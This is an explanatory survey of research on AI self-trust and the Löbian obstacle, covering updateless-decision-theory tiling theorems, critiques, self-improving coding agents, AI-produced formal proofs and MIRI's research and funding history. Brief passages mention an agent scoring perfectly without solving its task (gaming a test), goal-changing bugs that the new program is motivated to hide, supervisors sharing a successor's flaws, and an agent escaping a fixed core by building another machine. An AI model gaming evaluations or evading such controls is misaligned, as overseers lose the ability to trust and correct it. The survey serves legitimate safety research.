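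### From safe successors to stable decision rules

Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, set out to revive this work with *Seeking Collaborators* (2024). The post gives four reasons for studying tiling. Three are to find out when AI systems will want to preserve their safety-relevant properties, when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and whether AI systems will interfere with human decisions. The fourth is to test theories of rational choice. Demski had lost interest in agents that must prove every action safe, and now aimed to prove that a system as a whole has safety properties and will keep them.

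Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity and a particular list of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. The parent needs to establish only that no available modification looks better, not that the successor will achieve the goal. This is a weaker assurance, because an agent with a harmful goal can also trust its successor in this sense.

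Accurate beliefs are not enough even for this kind of trust. In the puzzle of counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying earns $45 on average. After seeing heads, an agent that cares only about what can still happen refuses, because paying would now just lose it $10. Its belief about the coin is correct and better informed than its earlier belief, yet its earlier self would have wanted to rewire it to pay.

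Causal and evidential decision theory, the two best-known theories of rational choice, both recommend refusing, while Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, recommends paying. An updateless agent responds to an observation in the way it would have chosen beforehand, using its original probabilities, or prior. Its earlier and later selves therefore judge every action by the same standard, and they agree even though the later self has learned more.

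In UDT 1.1, one of the theory's two versions, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, including a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behaviour affects the result. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is easy because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, and no part of it has to trust another. A realistic agent, however, cannot plan all its responses in advance.

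In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each response separately, so its choices may be poorly coordinated. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button on two occasions that it can tell apart. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance of choosing red on the other occasion is more than two thirds, red looks better now. It may then earn only $5, and it would gain by rewiring itself to choose green. Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it looks at least as good as the agent's own action. The result then follows quickly, but they consider it unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself depends on a bold assumption that its decisions are good.

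### An agent that gains nothing by rewiring itself

The main theorem lets the agent reason about its own decision rule. Imagine a robot that chooses a route at noon and decides in the evening whether to recharge. At noon it could also use a soldering iron to make sure that it will recharge. Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers such an action, given five assumptions:

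- *Limited self-modification.* Each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder, given that the robot would recharge in the evening anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* The robot considers all pairs of a noon action and an evening action. It expects to do at least as well by leaving the evening action to its own calculation of the best pair as it would by naming the best pair now. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)
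- *Action coordination.* The robot is certain that the evening action that looks best by itself is the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The robot is certain that it will do whatever its rule selects, though it need not know what that will be.

The proof compares soldering with the best ordinary action at noon:

1. By fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and recharging in the evening.
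2. That is one particular pair of actions, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary noon action with the evening action left to the calculation of the best pair.
4. By action coordination, that calculation picks the same evening action as the robot's usual rule.
5. The robot already knows that it will follow its usual rule, so line 3 describes simply taking the best ordinary action at noon.

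Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. The theorem does not settle ties, so a robot that values the two equally might still solder. Diffractor's proof needs a rule that breaks ties in favour of keeping the current design.

A proof-based parent can learn from its child's code that the child acts only on proofs, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving in general that those proofs are reliable. In the new theorem, knowledge of the decision procedure replaces reading the code. Two assumptions, faith in joint argmax and action coordination, replace the soundness schema by letting the agent infer "this action will be as good as any I could name now" from "my rule will select this action". Demski and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes a known barrier to these assumptions but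 does not show that a real agent can satisfy them.

Faith in joint argmax is the more demanding of the two. Suppose the robot values the best pair at $80 but expects only $70 if it leaves the evening's choice to its own later calculation, because it might miscalculate. It then expects to gain $10 by soldering. To expect no gain, it must value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

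The assumptions also require the robot to have expectations about its own expectations. The probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues allows a form of this self-reference, but no program can compute its probabilities.

### Letting the error shrink with experience

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the faith assumption by letting the agent expect up to ε less from its own calculation than from the best pair it can name. For the robot, ε is $10. Only line 3 of the proof uses this assumption, and the lines after it are exact equalities, so the error stays the same size and no self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε.

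To make the error shrink, the manuscript has the agent face the same kind of choice repeatedly. It uses a type of learner that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023. The learner considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. In the long run, the learner's estimates must match whatever a hypothesis promises, unless testing shows the promise is false. The learner also must not keep expecting more reward than it earns. Together these requirements raise its average reward to the value of the best pair, so the average error falls to 0.

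Errors can continue forever even if their average approaches 0. An agent that made an error on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make only 20 in the first million rounds, but it would never stop making them. That is tolerable when a mistake loses the agent one round's reward, but much less reassuring when a single mistake could lead it to replace its decision rule permanently.

Action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure can also be slightly wrong, and each adds an error to the total. These errors also average out to 0 if the agent's estimates track its actual rewards, its relevant probabilities match observed frequencies, and certain conditions on the structure of its choices hold. The most important condition is branch independence, meaning that the agent does not treat its choice in one situation as evidence about its choice in another.

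The manuscript gives an example of what can otherwise go wrong. Suppose the agent chooses A or B in one situation and X or Y in another, with these rewards:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But if the agent believes it would also choose Y if it chose A, and X if it chose B, then it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B. It would get 0.9 if it could choose A and rewire itself to choose X, so it has a reason to modify itself.

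There are two ways to do without branch independence. One is to consider only arrangements in which the agent's actual choice in the first situation is the best response to every possible choice in the second. The agent can check this from its own estimates, but the best arrangement overall may not qualify. The other is to explore, trying every combination infinitely often but ever more rarely, for example on 10 of the first 100 rounds and 1,000 of the first million. If each combination keeps the same average reward, the agent learns which is best. Exploration broke Diffractor's proof because that proof had to hold on every turn, but here only the long-run average matters, and the average reward lost to exploring shrinks to 0. An agent that makes the decision only once cannot use this method.

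The agent never has to test a permanent change to itself, because fairness lets it learn what soldering is worth by pretending to solder and then recharging. This works only because each self-modification fixes a single response. A new program would change many responses at once, and the manuscript does not settle what happens if the successor has its own inductor with its own prices. Demski and colleagues think the limit on self-modification can be weakened considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

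Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), models self-modification differently. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), any action may now have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, and self-modifying actions are no longer a separate class with known and certain effects. Demski describes this as an incremental improvement.

### Whose prior?

An updateless agent judges everything by its prior, which is awkward if its beliefs improve as it thinks. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that judged all its later choices by them would be acting on more or less arbitrary beliefs.

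Demski and colleagues look for a solution in a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If, on tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the practice flips it saw, the agent should use those flips to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead considers how often the agent would pay across all the practice flips it might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips and pay, as it would with a fair coin. Updateless agents therefore learn from evidence in the ordinary way unless they have a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat what they learn by thinking in the same way.

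To state this precisely, they must specify what such an agent observes. They suggest that it observes its complete list of beliefs, but a sentence listing all the inductor's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced that day. Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences that make each day's change in prices an ordinary update on learning the new list. The rules still permit absurd beliefs, such as certainty that the prices will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this kind would support a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

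In *Coherent Care* (2026), an essay written while preparing the next theorem, Demski defends updateless decision theory but considers its need for a prior a real drawback. The theory gives an optimal way of deciding for each problem in which the agent's beliefs fit the facts, but no single way is optimal for all of these problems, because each calls for its own prior. An agent can share a prior with its later self, but a person and an AI may not even describe the world in the same terms. The drawback is therefore more serious for trust between people and AIs, which is the kind Demski most wants to understand.

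*Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a project that returns to agents which update their beliefs in the usual way. One logical inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and another represents the progress of AI. The aim is to work out when one should trust the other.

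## Whether the obstacle matters for real AI systems

Nobody has built an AI that acts only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied such agents hoping to learn about reasoners in general. Critics doubted from early on that the findings would apply that widely. Some programs now rewrite their own code, and others write formal proofs millions of lines long, so we can compare the critics' objections with real systems.

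### Estimating what a successor is worth

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the probabilistic reflection principle, doubts that the problem behind it matters much for AI safety. In his essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on the website Arbital, Christiano imagines an AI that shares our values and estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do. When this AI considers building a successor, it can estimate how well things would go with that successor, as it would any other quantity. If its estimates don't err in a predictable direction, it will give the successor about the right weight in its plans, without any theorem about the successor's proofs. Christiano concludes that developers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can safely leave it to such an AI.

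People have no axiom that whatever they believe is true. They trust their own judgment as far as experience has shown it to be good. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgments like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that new information can override. For example, suppose an agent learns that it gives a probability of 49 per cent to the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". It now has proof that the sentence is true, so it changes its mind and believes it. (The sentence has to refer to the earlier probability, or it becomes false as soon as the agent believes it.)

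A designer might also leave a valid pattern of reasoning out of the first AI. If that AI regards the pattern as an error, it may design successors that reject it too, which would make the mistake permanent. Christiano doubts this, because an effective reasoner will tend to adopt any pattern that leads to correct predictions.

MIRI treats logic as a model of reasoning in general. If every robust way of reasoning resembles logic closely enough, whatever blocks a proof will also cause problems for a reasoner that never writes one. The research on probability supports this only partly. Löb's argument fails for a logical inductor, so the obstacle does not carry over in its original form. But agents that rely on probabilistic reflection can still put off pressing the button forever, and Demski and colleagues had to assume that an agent expects its own later choices to be good. Christiano starts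 from much the same assumption, since an AI that estimates everything well also estimates the value of a successor's unpredictable decisions well. He acknowledges that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy.

Today's AI systems can write proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. But it chose what to try next using judgment acquired in training, and used Lean to check the results. Löb's theorem limits what Lean can prove about its own logic, but that doesn't restrict what Claude can choose to try.

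### The reviews of the HOL4 paper

The question of relevance also came up in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which includes three reviews of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on model polymorphism, one by an outside expert and two by internal reviewers.

The external reviewer called the results "an important milestone" towards the formal analysis of systems that have some understanding of themselves. As far as the reviewer knew, no earlier system had supported this kind of reasoning about proofs about proofs, to any depth, in a general-purpose logic with computer-checked proofs. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because few people have both the knowledge of logic and the software skills it requires. One of those 20 could probably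 finish the implementation in well under a year.

The same reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet applied their theorems to a self-updating program, and apparently had no working checker inside HOL for the proofs such a program would receive. The reviewer recommended a follow-up project built around a specific piece of software. Kumar's attempt to build a Botworld agent was such a project, and its difficulties justify the reviewer's warning that the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict.

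Open Philanthropy asked the external reviewer to assess the paper's contribution to the theory of good reasoning, and the internal reviewers to assess its relevance to AI safety. Both internal reviewers thought that practical AI systems were unlikely to run into the problem, but one was more confident than the other.

The first internal reviewer agreed with Christiano but thought that anyone who considered the matter settled had probably not engaged with the case for the research. That case was that proof is a powerful method, that nobody fully understands how to apply it to self-modifying systems, and that future reasoners might meet some of the same difficulties. But the reviewer expected that a probabilistic reasoner could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, and thought it likely that developers would train systems to reason well and that the reliability of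 these systems would be an empirical question. The reviewer rated the work about as promising as other AI safety research. Its assumptions seemed somewhat less plausible than usual, but if they held, the case for its relevance was stronger than usual.

The second internal reviewer thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research. The reviewer expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic where it helps. They also thought there were easier solutions than model polymorphism, even for an AI that did act on proofs.

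The first reviewer's expectation about training fits well with the language models that followed. Developers train these models without knowing in detail how they reason, then test how reliable they are.

### Finite chains and fixed cores

The second reviewer described two easier solutions. One is to add enough soundness axioms for some large finite number of generations. The other is to divide the agent into modules and let it improve some of them as long as they keep certain fairly weak properties. The reviewer acknowledged that MIRI knew of both and did not find them fully satisfying.

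The required length of a finite chain depends on what uses up a level. Christiano thinks tens of major changes are enough. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency by more than 13, and by then the original designers' work is obsolete. An agent that delays installing improvements until they add up to 30 per cent loses less than a quarter of its speed by waiting. If only upgrades used up levels, an agent that started a hundred levels up would have plenty.

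Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent also uses up a level whenever it leaves itself unchanged. At one decision per second, a million levels would then last less than twelve days. A hundred-digit number of levels would outlast any physical machine, so a finite chain is workable for a proof-based agent. But it explains less about how any reasoner can come to trust another as capable as itself, which is what researchers studied such agents to understand.

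In a system with a fixed core, the core evaluates changes to the rest of the system, which is not allowed to change the core itself. The core never has to approve its own successor, so it never has to prove its own logic sound. But the system can never improve the core, even if the designers made a mistake in it. The agent might also get around the restriction by building a separate machine without the core. And if the fixed part is only a training algorithm, it might produce a system with inner parts that make their own plans, including plans to improve themselves.

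### What counts as trust

In the 2013 report, one agent trusts another only if it can prove that the other's conclusions will be true. Morgan Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, objects that an agent could not trust even itself by this standard, because no agent can prove that its logic describes the world correctly. For example, a chess program whose rules leave out castling can reason validly and still reach false conclusions about a game. Rogers sees the obstacle as an elaborate version of David Hume's problem of induction, which is that pure logic cannot justify our expectations about the consequences of our actions.

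For Rogers, soundness concerns how a logic's symbols connect to what they stand for. An agent that acts on its reasoning must already believe that this connection holds, though the belief is not a theorem of its logic. The same belief covers other agents' proofs, because a valid proof is equally good whoever finds it. The agent can also test the belief against experience, and change its logic or its interpretation of the symbols when it finds an error. Rogers claims that accepting such beliefs "immediately dissolves" the obstacle.

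In the comments, Demski asked what the agent does with this belief. If the agent adds the belief to its axioms, it gets a stronger logic that justifies trust only in the original one, as in the descending chain. If the agent does not reason with the belief, it is the same agent as before, and the 2013 result still applies.

Rogers replied that the agent uses the belief only when it applies a finished piece of reasoning to the world. The child may have any beliefs, even inconsistent ones, as long as it produces valid proofs in the shared logic. But the obstacle concerns approving a child before seeing its proofs, not accepting a proof that the child presents. Rogers regarded whether the child will act well on its reasoning as a separate problem. Demski considered it the main one, since the aim was to let an agent decide to delegate.

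Demski later conceded that insisting on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable had been a mistake, and noted that the 2013 report says only that Löb's theorem seems to present one. Rogers is right that a reasonable agent relies on its logic without proving it sound. A designer could apply this by programming the agent to install any successor that acts only on valid proofs, without requiring a proof that doing so is safe. This is close to the earlier proposal to use a separate test for changes to the agent's own code, and it works only if one can draw a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world.

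### A billion small changes

Ordinary human confidence may be enough for one self-modification but not for very many. One defender of MIRI's research asked critics to imagine a person whose mind runs on a computer and who tries to become far more intelligent, while keeping the same values, by making billions of small changes to that mind. The defender expected the person either to let some harmful changes through despite careful reasoning, and so end up with different values or stop functioning, or to realise how much confidence each change requires and give up on most of them. Formally verified proofs were the only way the defender knew to become confident enough.

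If a billion changes carry equal and independent risks, a 99 per cent chance of surviving them all requires a risk per change of no more than about one in 100 billion. For fifty changes, the limit is about one in 5,000.

Christiano rejects both the figure of a billion changes and the assumption that their failures are independent. Ordinary software updates contain many small changes, which tend to fail together, so the risk does not multiply as the simple calculation suggests. The most worrying kind of bug leaves a program working almost exactly as intended but subtly changes its goal and gives the new program a reason to hide the change. Because this failure is so specific, avoiding it is probably much easier than avoiding all bugs. Earlier versions of a system can also monitor later ones, and Christiano thinks an unexpected situation is unlikely to cause bugs in several supervising systems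 at once.

These replies greatly reduce the confidence that each change needs, but they partly conflict. If related changes tend to fail together, an earlier version that supervises its successor may fail along with it. The two share most of their design, so the supervisor may have the same flaw it is supposed to notice.

Another critic suggested using existing methods of program verification. An AI could restrict itself to changes that are easy to analyse, for example by grouping all the situations it might face into a finite number of types and checking every transition between them. The defender replied that these methods examine one particular program in detail, and the first AI in a long line of successors cannot examine the millionth that way. It can only argue in general terms that a builder of safe AIs will produce another builder of safe AIs, and that argument faces the Löbian obstacle.

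### Self-improvement without proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They argue that proof is impossible in practice for today's AI systems. For example, a new tool for running tests may look useful to a programming agent but confuse it, depending on how the underlying model was trained.

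Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an agent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, as are agents with fewer offspring.
2. Have this agent study the records of its own test runs, propose one new feature, and add the feature to its own code.
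3. Test the new agent on programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive. Otherwise discard it.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark on which agents solve problems in existing software projects, every new agent attempts 10 tasks. Those that pass this stage attempt 50 more, and the most successful attempt another 140.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

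Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler versions, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, each modification built on the latest working version instead of one from the archive, so a bad change made later progress harder. The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the tasks and the best new agent solved 59.5 per cent.

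The obstacle does not arise in this system because no agent has to approve its successor. The agents cannot edit the procedure that selects parents, runs the tests and maintains the archive. The language model inside them is also fixed, so a new agent keeps its parent's basic abilities and tendencies even though its code has changed. A bad change does little damage, because the parent remains in the archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and the search still continued from them. In the Löbian problem, by contrast, the parent hands over control and may not get it back.

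Tests provide much less assurance than proofs. Even if an agent succeeded on all 200 tasks, its true failure rate on tasks of the same kind could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent. Tests also measure only what their designers thought to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, for example, repeated self-improvement could amplify misaligned behaviour with each generation. In a separate experiment, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated environments and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. For future systems, they suggest an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

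The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea that the value of a rewrite includes the later rewrites it leads to, but the system measures this value, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would have proved it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A system that can change more of that procedure can rely less on a fixed core to catch its mistakes.

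### Changes that carry their own proofs

Amin would keep the requirement for proof but drop the requirement that the system prove its own logic can be trusted. Amin starts from the long history of programming languages that let a program inspect and change the rules by which it runs. Researchers largely turned away from unrestricted versions because proving anything about programs written in them was so hard. For example, replacing "1 + 2" with "3" in a program normally doesn't affect the result, but a program that can read its own source code can tell the two apart, so even this replacement may change what it does.

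Amin's remedy again pairs an untrusted proposer with a trusted checker, here called a gate. The gate may require a proof, but it can also accept other evidence, such as a record of a trial run in isolation. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this pattern and uses benchmark results as evidence.

In Amin's example of an interpreter that changes its own rules, the gate accepts only changes that preserve every earlier result, so even the millionth version preserves the results of the first. No agent has to predict later changes, because the gate checks each one before accepting it. But the gate would also reject a change that corrected an error in an earlier result.

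The gate's rule for accepting changes can change too. Amin's design stacks interpreters in levels and stores the rule for changing each level in the level above. A program may propose a new rule, but the proposal has to pass the gate one level up. Only the kernel that checks the proofs stays outside this process, and the Löbian obstacle would return if the system had to justify replacing that kernel with another that used the same logic. Amin's open questions include the theory of repeated reflection and which combinations of system and gate cannot work even in principle.

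### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs of this kind used to be too expensive for most software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because a language model's mistakes do little harm when a small, verified program checks its proofs.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a test of this approach on existing software. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). Fuzz testing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it crash.

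OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how software converted each existing fuzz test into a formal statement about every possible input up to 64 megabytes, which Claude then proved in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Testing could not cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. A typical compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

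The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer. Claude prepared fixes for these bugs. Separately, it proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used data compression method, conforms to its published standard.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the main proofs cover 239 specific ways of calling the libraries. For each, they show that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't apply to faults in a real processor. Most of them also don't show that a library gives the right answer, so one that always returned the wrong result without crashing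 could satisfy the same statement.

None of this requires a system to certify its own logic. The libraries don't act on proofs, so Claude can prove what their instructions do without proving that Rocq is sound. The people who use the result trust Rocq from outside, as mathematicians trust PA. They don't have to trust Claude, which has the role of the untrusted proposer in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's design. Claude would meet the Löbian obstacle only if it had to verify, in Rocq alone, a program that acts on Rocq proofs.

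As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more what they prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof applies only to a particular model of a program and a particular specification. They argue that choosing these well is now harder than writing the proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different things when they call a system verified.

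### Why the proofs do not reach a trained network

The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds stored numbers. The model's behaviour depends on these numbers, which come from training and may run to many billions. A proof like the ones for the 123 libraries might show that the program never crashes, whatever text a user enters. But the same proof could still hold if someone replaced the numbers with those of a model trained to deceive its users.

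To prove something useful about a model's behaviour, one would first have to define good behaviour precisely enough for a proof assistant. Nobody has defined "gives honest advice" or "pursues the same goal as its predecessor" as exactly as "exits without a memory error" is defined for a processor. One would then have to prove that the numbers in the model lead to good behaviour for every input, and training does not produce an explanation on which to base such a proof.

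An AI company can therefore use proofs to check much of the code that a model writes, and perhaps the code that runs the model. But it still has to test whether a newly trained model has kept the goals of the previous one, and judge how far good results will carry over to situations the tests did not include.

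## How the obstacle shaped MIRI's research from 2011 to 2026

MIRI's researchers agreed with their critics that advanced AI systems would probably not act only on proofs, but they still made the obstacle one of their main research problems for several years. A former MIRI researcher was still working on tiling in 2026. Announcements, research plans and grant records from this period help to distinguish the obstacle's effects on MIRI from changes that had other causes.

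### From a talk to a research programme

The Singularity Institute, which changed its name to MIRI in 2013, at first mostly wrote for the public about AI safety and co-hosted the Singularity Summit. As *AI reflection problem* records, Yudkowsky's talk at the 2011 summit was largely about how an AI could prove things about its own proofs, and modify itself on that basis, without losing the ability to do so again. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute made technical research its main activity only in 2013, so the problem is older than the research programme.

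Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Barasz met for the first research workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012. They substantially refined the work on tiling agents, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's June 2013 post announcing a draft of the report. They also worked out Christiano's probabilistic logic.

MIRI linked this logic more closely to the obstacle over time. In March 2013, MIRI (2013) presented it as a way around the paradoxes of self-reference, with another use in set theory, and added that nobody had explored whether a similar approach could get around Löb's theorem. A few months later, MIRI called the result "an attack on the Löbian obstacle". The obstacle was probably part of the motive from the start, but MIRI gave it less emphasis in the first account.

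A second workshop, in April 2013, lasted three weeks and brought in eight more people. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, the participants improved the logic's reflection principle and Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, and developed earlier work by LaVictoire into the paper on FairBot and PrudentBot. Of these, only parametric polymorphism had begun as an answer to the obstacle.

MIRI advertised its next workshop, in July 2013, as one on the Löbian obstacle, but the main result was about logical uncertainty, the study of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it has not had time to prove or refute. The eight participants also took up Demski's earlier work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They proved that a method which becomes certain of every true Π1 statement can give a probability approaching 0 to true Π2 statements, which have the form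 "for every x there is a y such that ...". The obstacle had brought the group together, but Demski had been working on logical uncertainty since at least 2012.

Even in 2013, the obstacle was only one part of MIRI's plan. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky describes the plan as gathering people who could identify all the theoretical problems on the way to safe AI, and finding the money to pay them. His next task was to write up a batch of open problems as quickly as possible, and the tiling report was the second of these write-ups.

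Self-trust was a main topic at five of MIRI's six workshops in 2012 and 2013. The other, in September 2013, was on decision theory. MIRI held one workshop in 2014, on a mixture of problems, and six in 2015, of which three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection. It lists thirteen for 2016 to 2018, and only one of these was on self-reference. Participants at another discussed which decision theories agents end up with when they modify themselves.

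### One problem among eight

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's first technical agenda. Four of its six topics fall under "highly reliable agent designs": realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. Each of these four topics includes two technical problems, and the Löbian obstacle is one of the eight.

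Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that mattered specifically for alignment, that few other people were studying, that researchers could make progress on immediately, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. Their agenda omits program verification, for example, because many researchers already worked on it. The Löbian obstacle fits the last condition well, because anyone who left it to an AI would already have to trust that AI's reasoning about its successors.

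MIRI researchers anticipated the objection that it was too early to study self-improvement before anyone had a good theory of logical uncertainty. They answered that work on self-improvement could show what such a theory needed to achieve. This is good evidence that MIRI hoped the obstacle would guide its other research.

The agenda also gives a reason unrelated to Löb's theorem for studying logical uncertainty: someone can know exactly how a machine works and still not have worked out what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein trace the study of probabilities for logical sentences back to at least 1955, so MIRI could have discovered the subject without the obstacle.

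### The case for funding

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and had them reviewed before deciding on a grant. MIRI chose the HOL4 paper on model polymorphism and four results on logical uncertainty. It somewhat favoured work by newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request, so the selection probably understates how much MIRI valued its earlier work on self-trust.

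In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed with the reviewers that real agents would rely on heuristics, but argued that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either.

Soares also rejected the easier solutions that one reviewer had proposed. MIRI had tried dividing the agent into modules and quickly found that this did not help, and a long finite chain of successors would leave the underlying problem unexplained. MIRI's method was to look for problems in designing a safe AI that its researchers could not solve even with a computer the size of Jupiter.

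Soares thought the real disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers was about two other points. He thought, more than they did, that advanced AI would be hard to make safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrived first.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations. It also concluded, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. Its advisers compared the five results to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The HOL4 paper was an exception, although Soares had given it only a 10 per cent chance of a good external review.

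Open Philanthropy therefore gave $500,000 rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It made the grant because its own assessment might be wrong, MIRI could bring more people and more varied ideas into the field, and the research might improve. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work explaining the problem of giving AI the right values, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. None of these reasons depended on the obstacle. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date.

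| Date of award | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |

The dates of the first two awards come from the records of Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. The date of the third comes from Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019).

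Logical induction explains much of the increase in Open Philanthropy's funding in 2017. During the 2016 review, the result was confidential and not yet written up, and only Christiano and one Open Philanthropy officer assessed it. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* reports that a leading machine learning researcher later reviewed it very favourably. Open Philanthropy had found nobody else of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It remained sceptical on balance, but now saw a stronger case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

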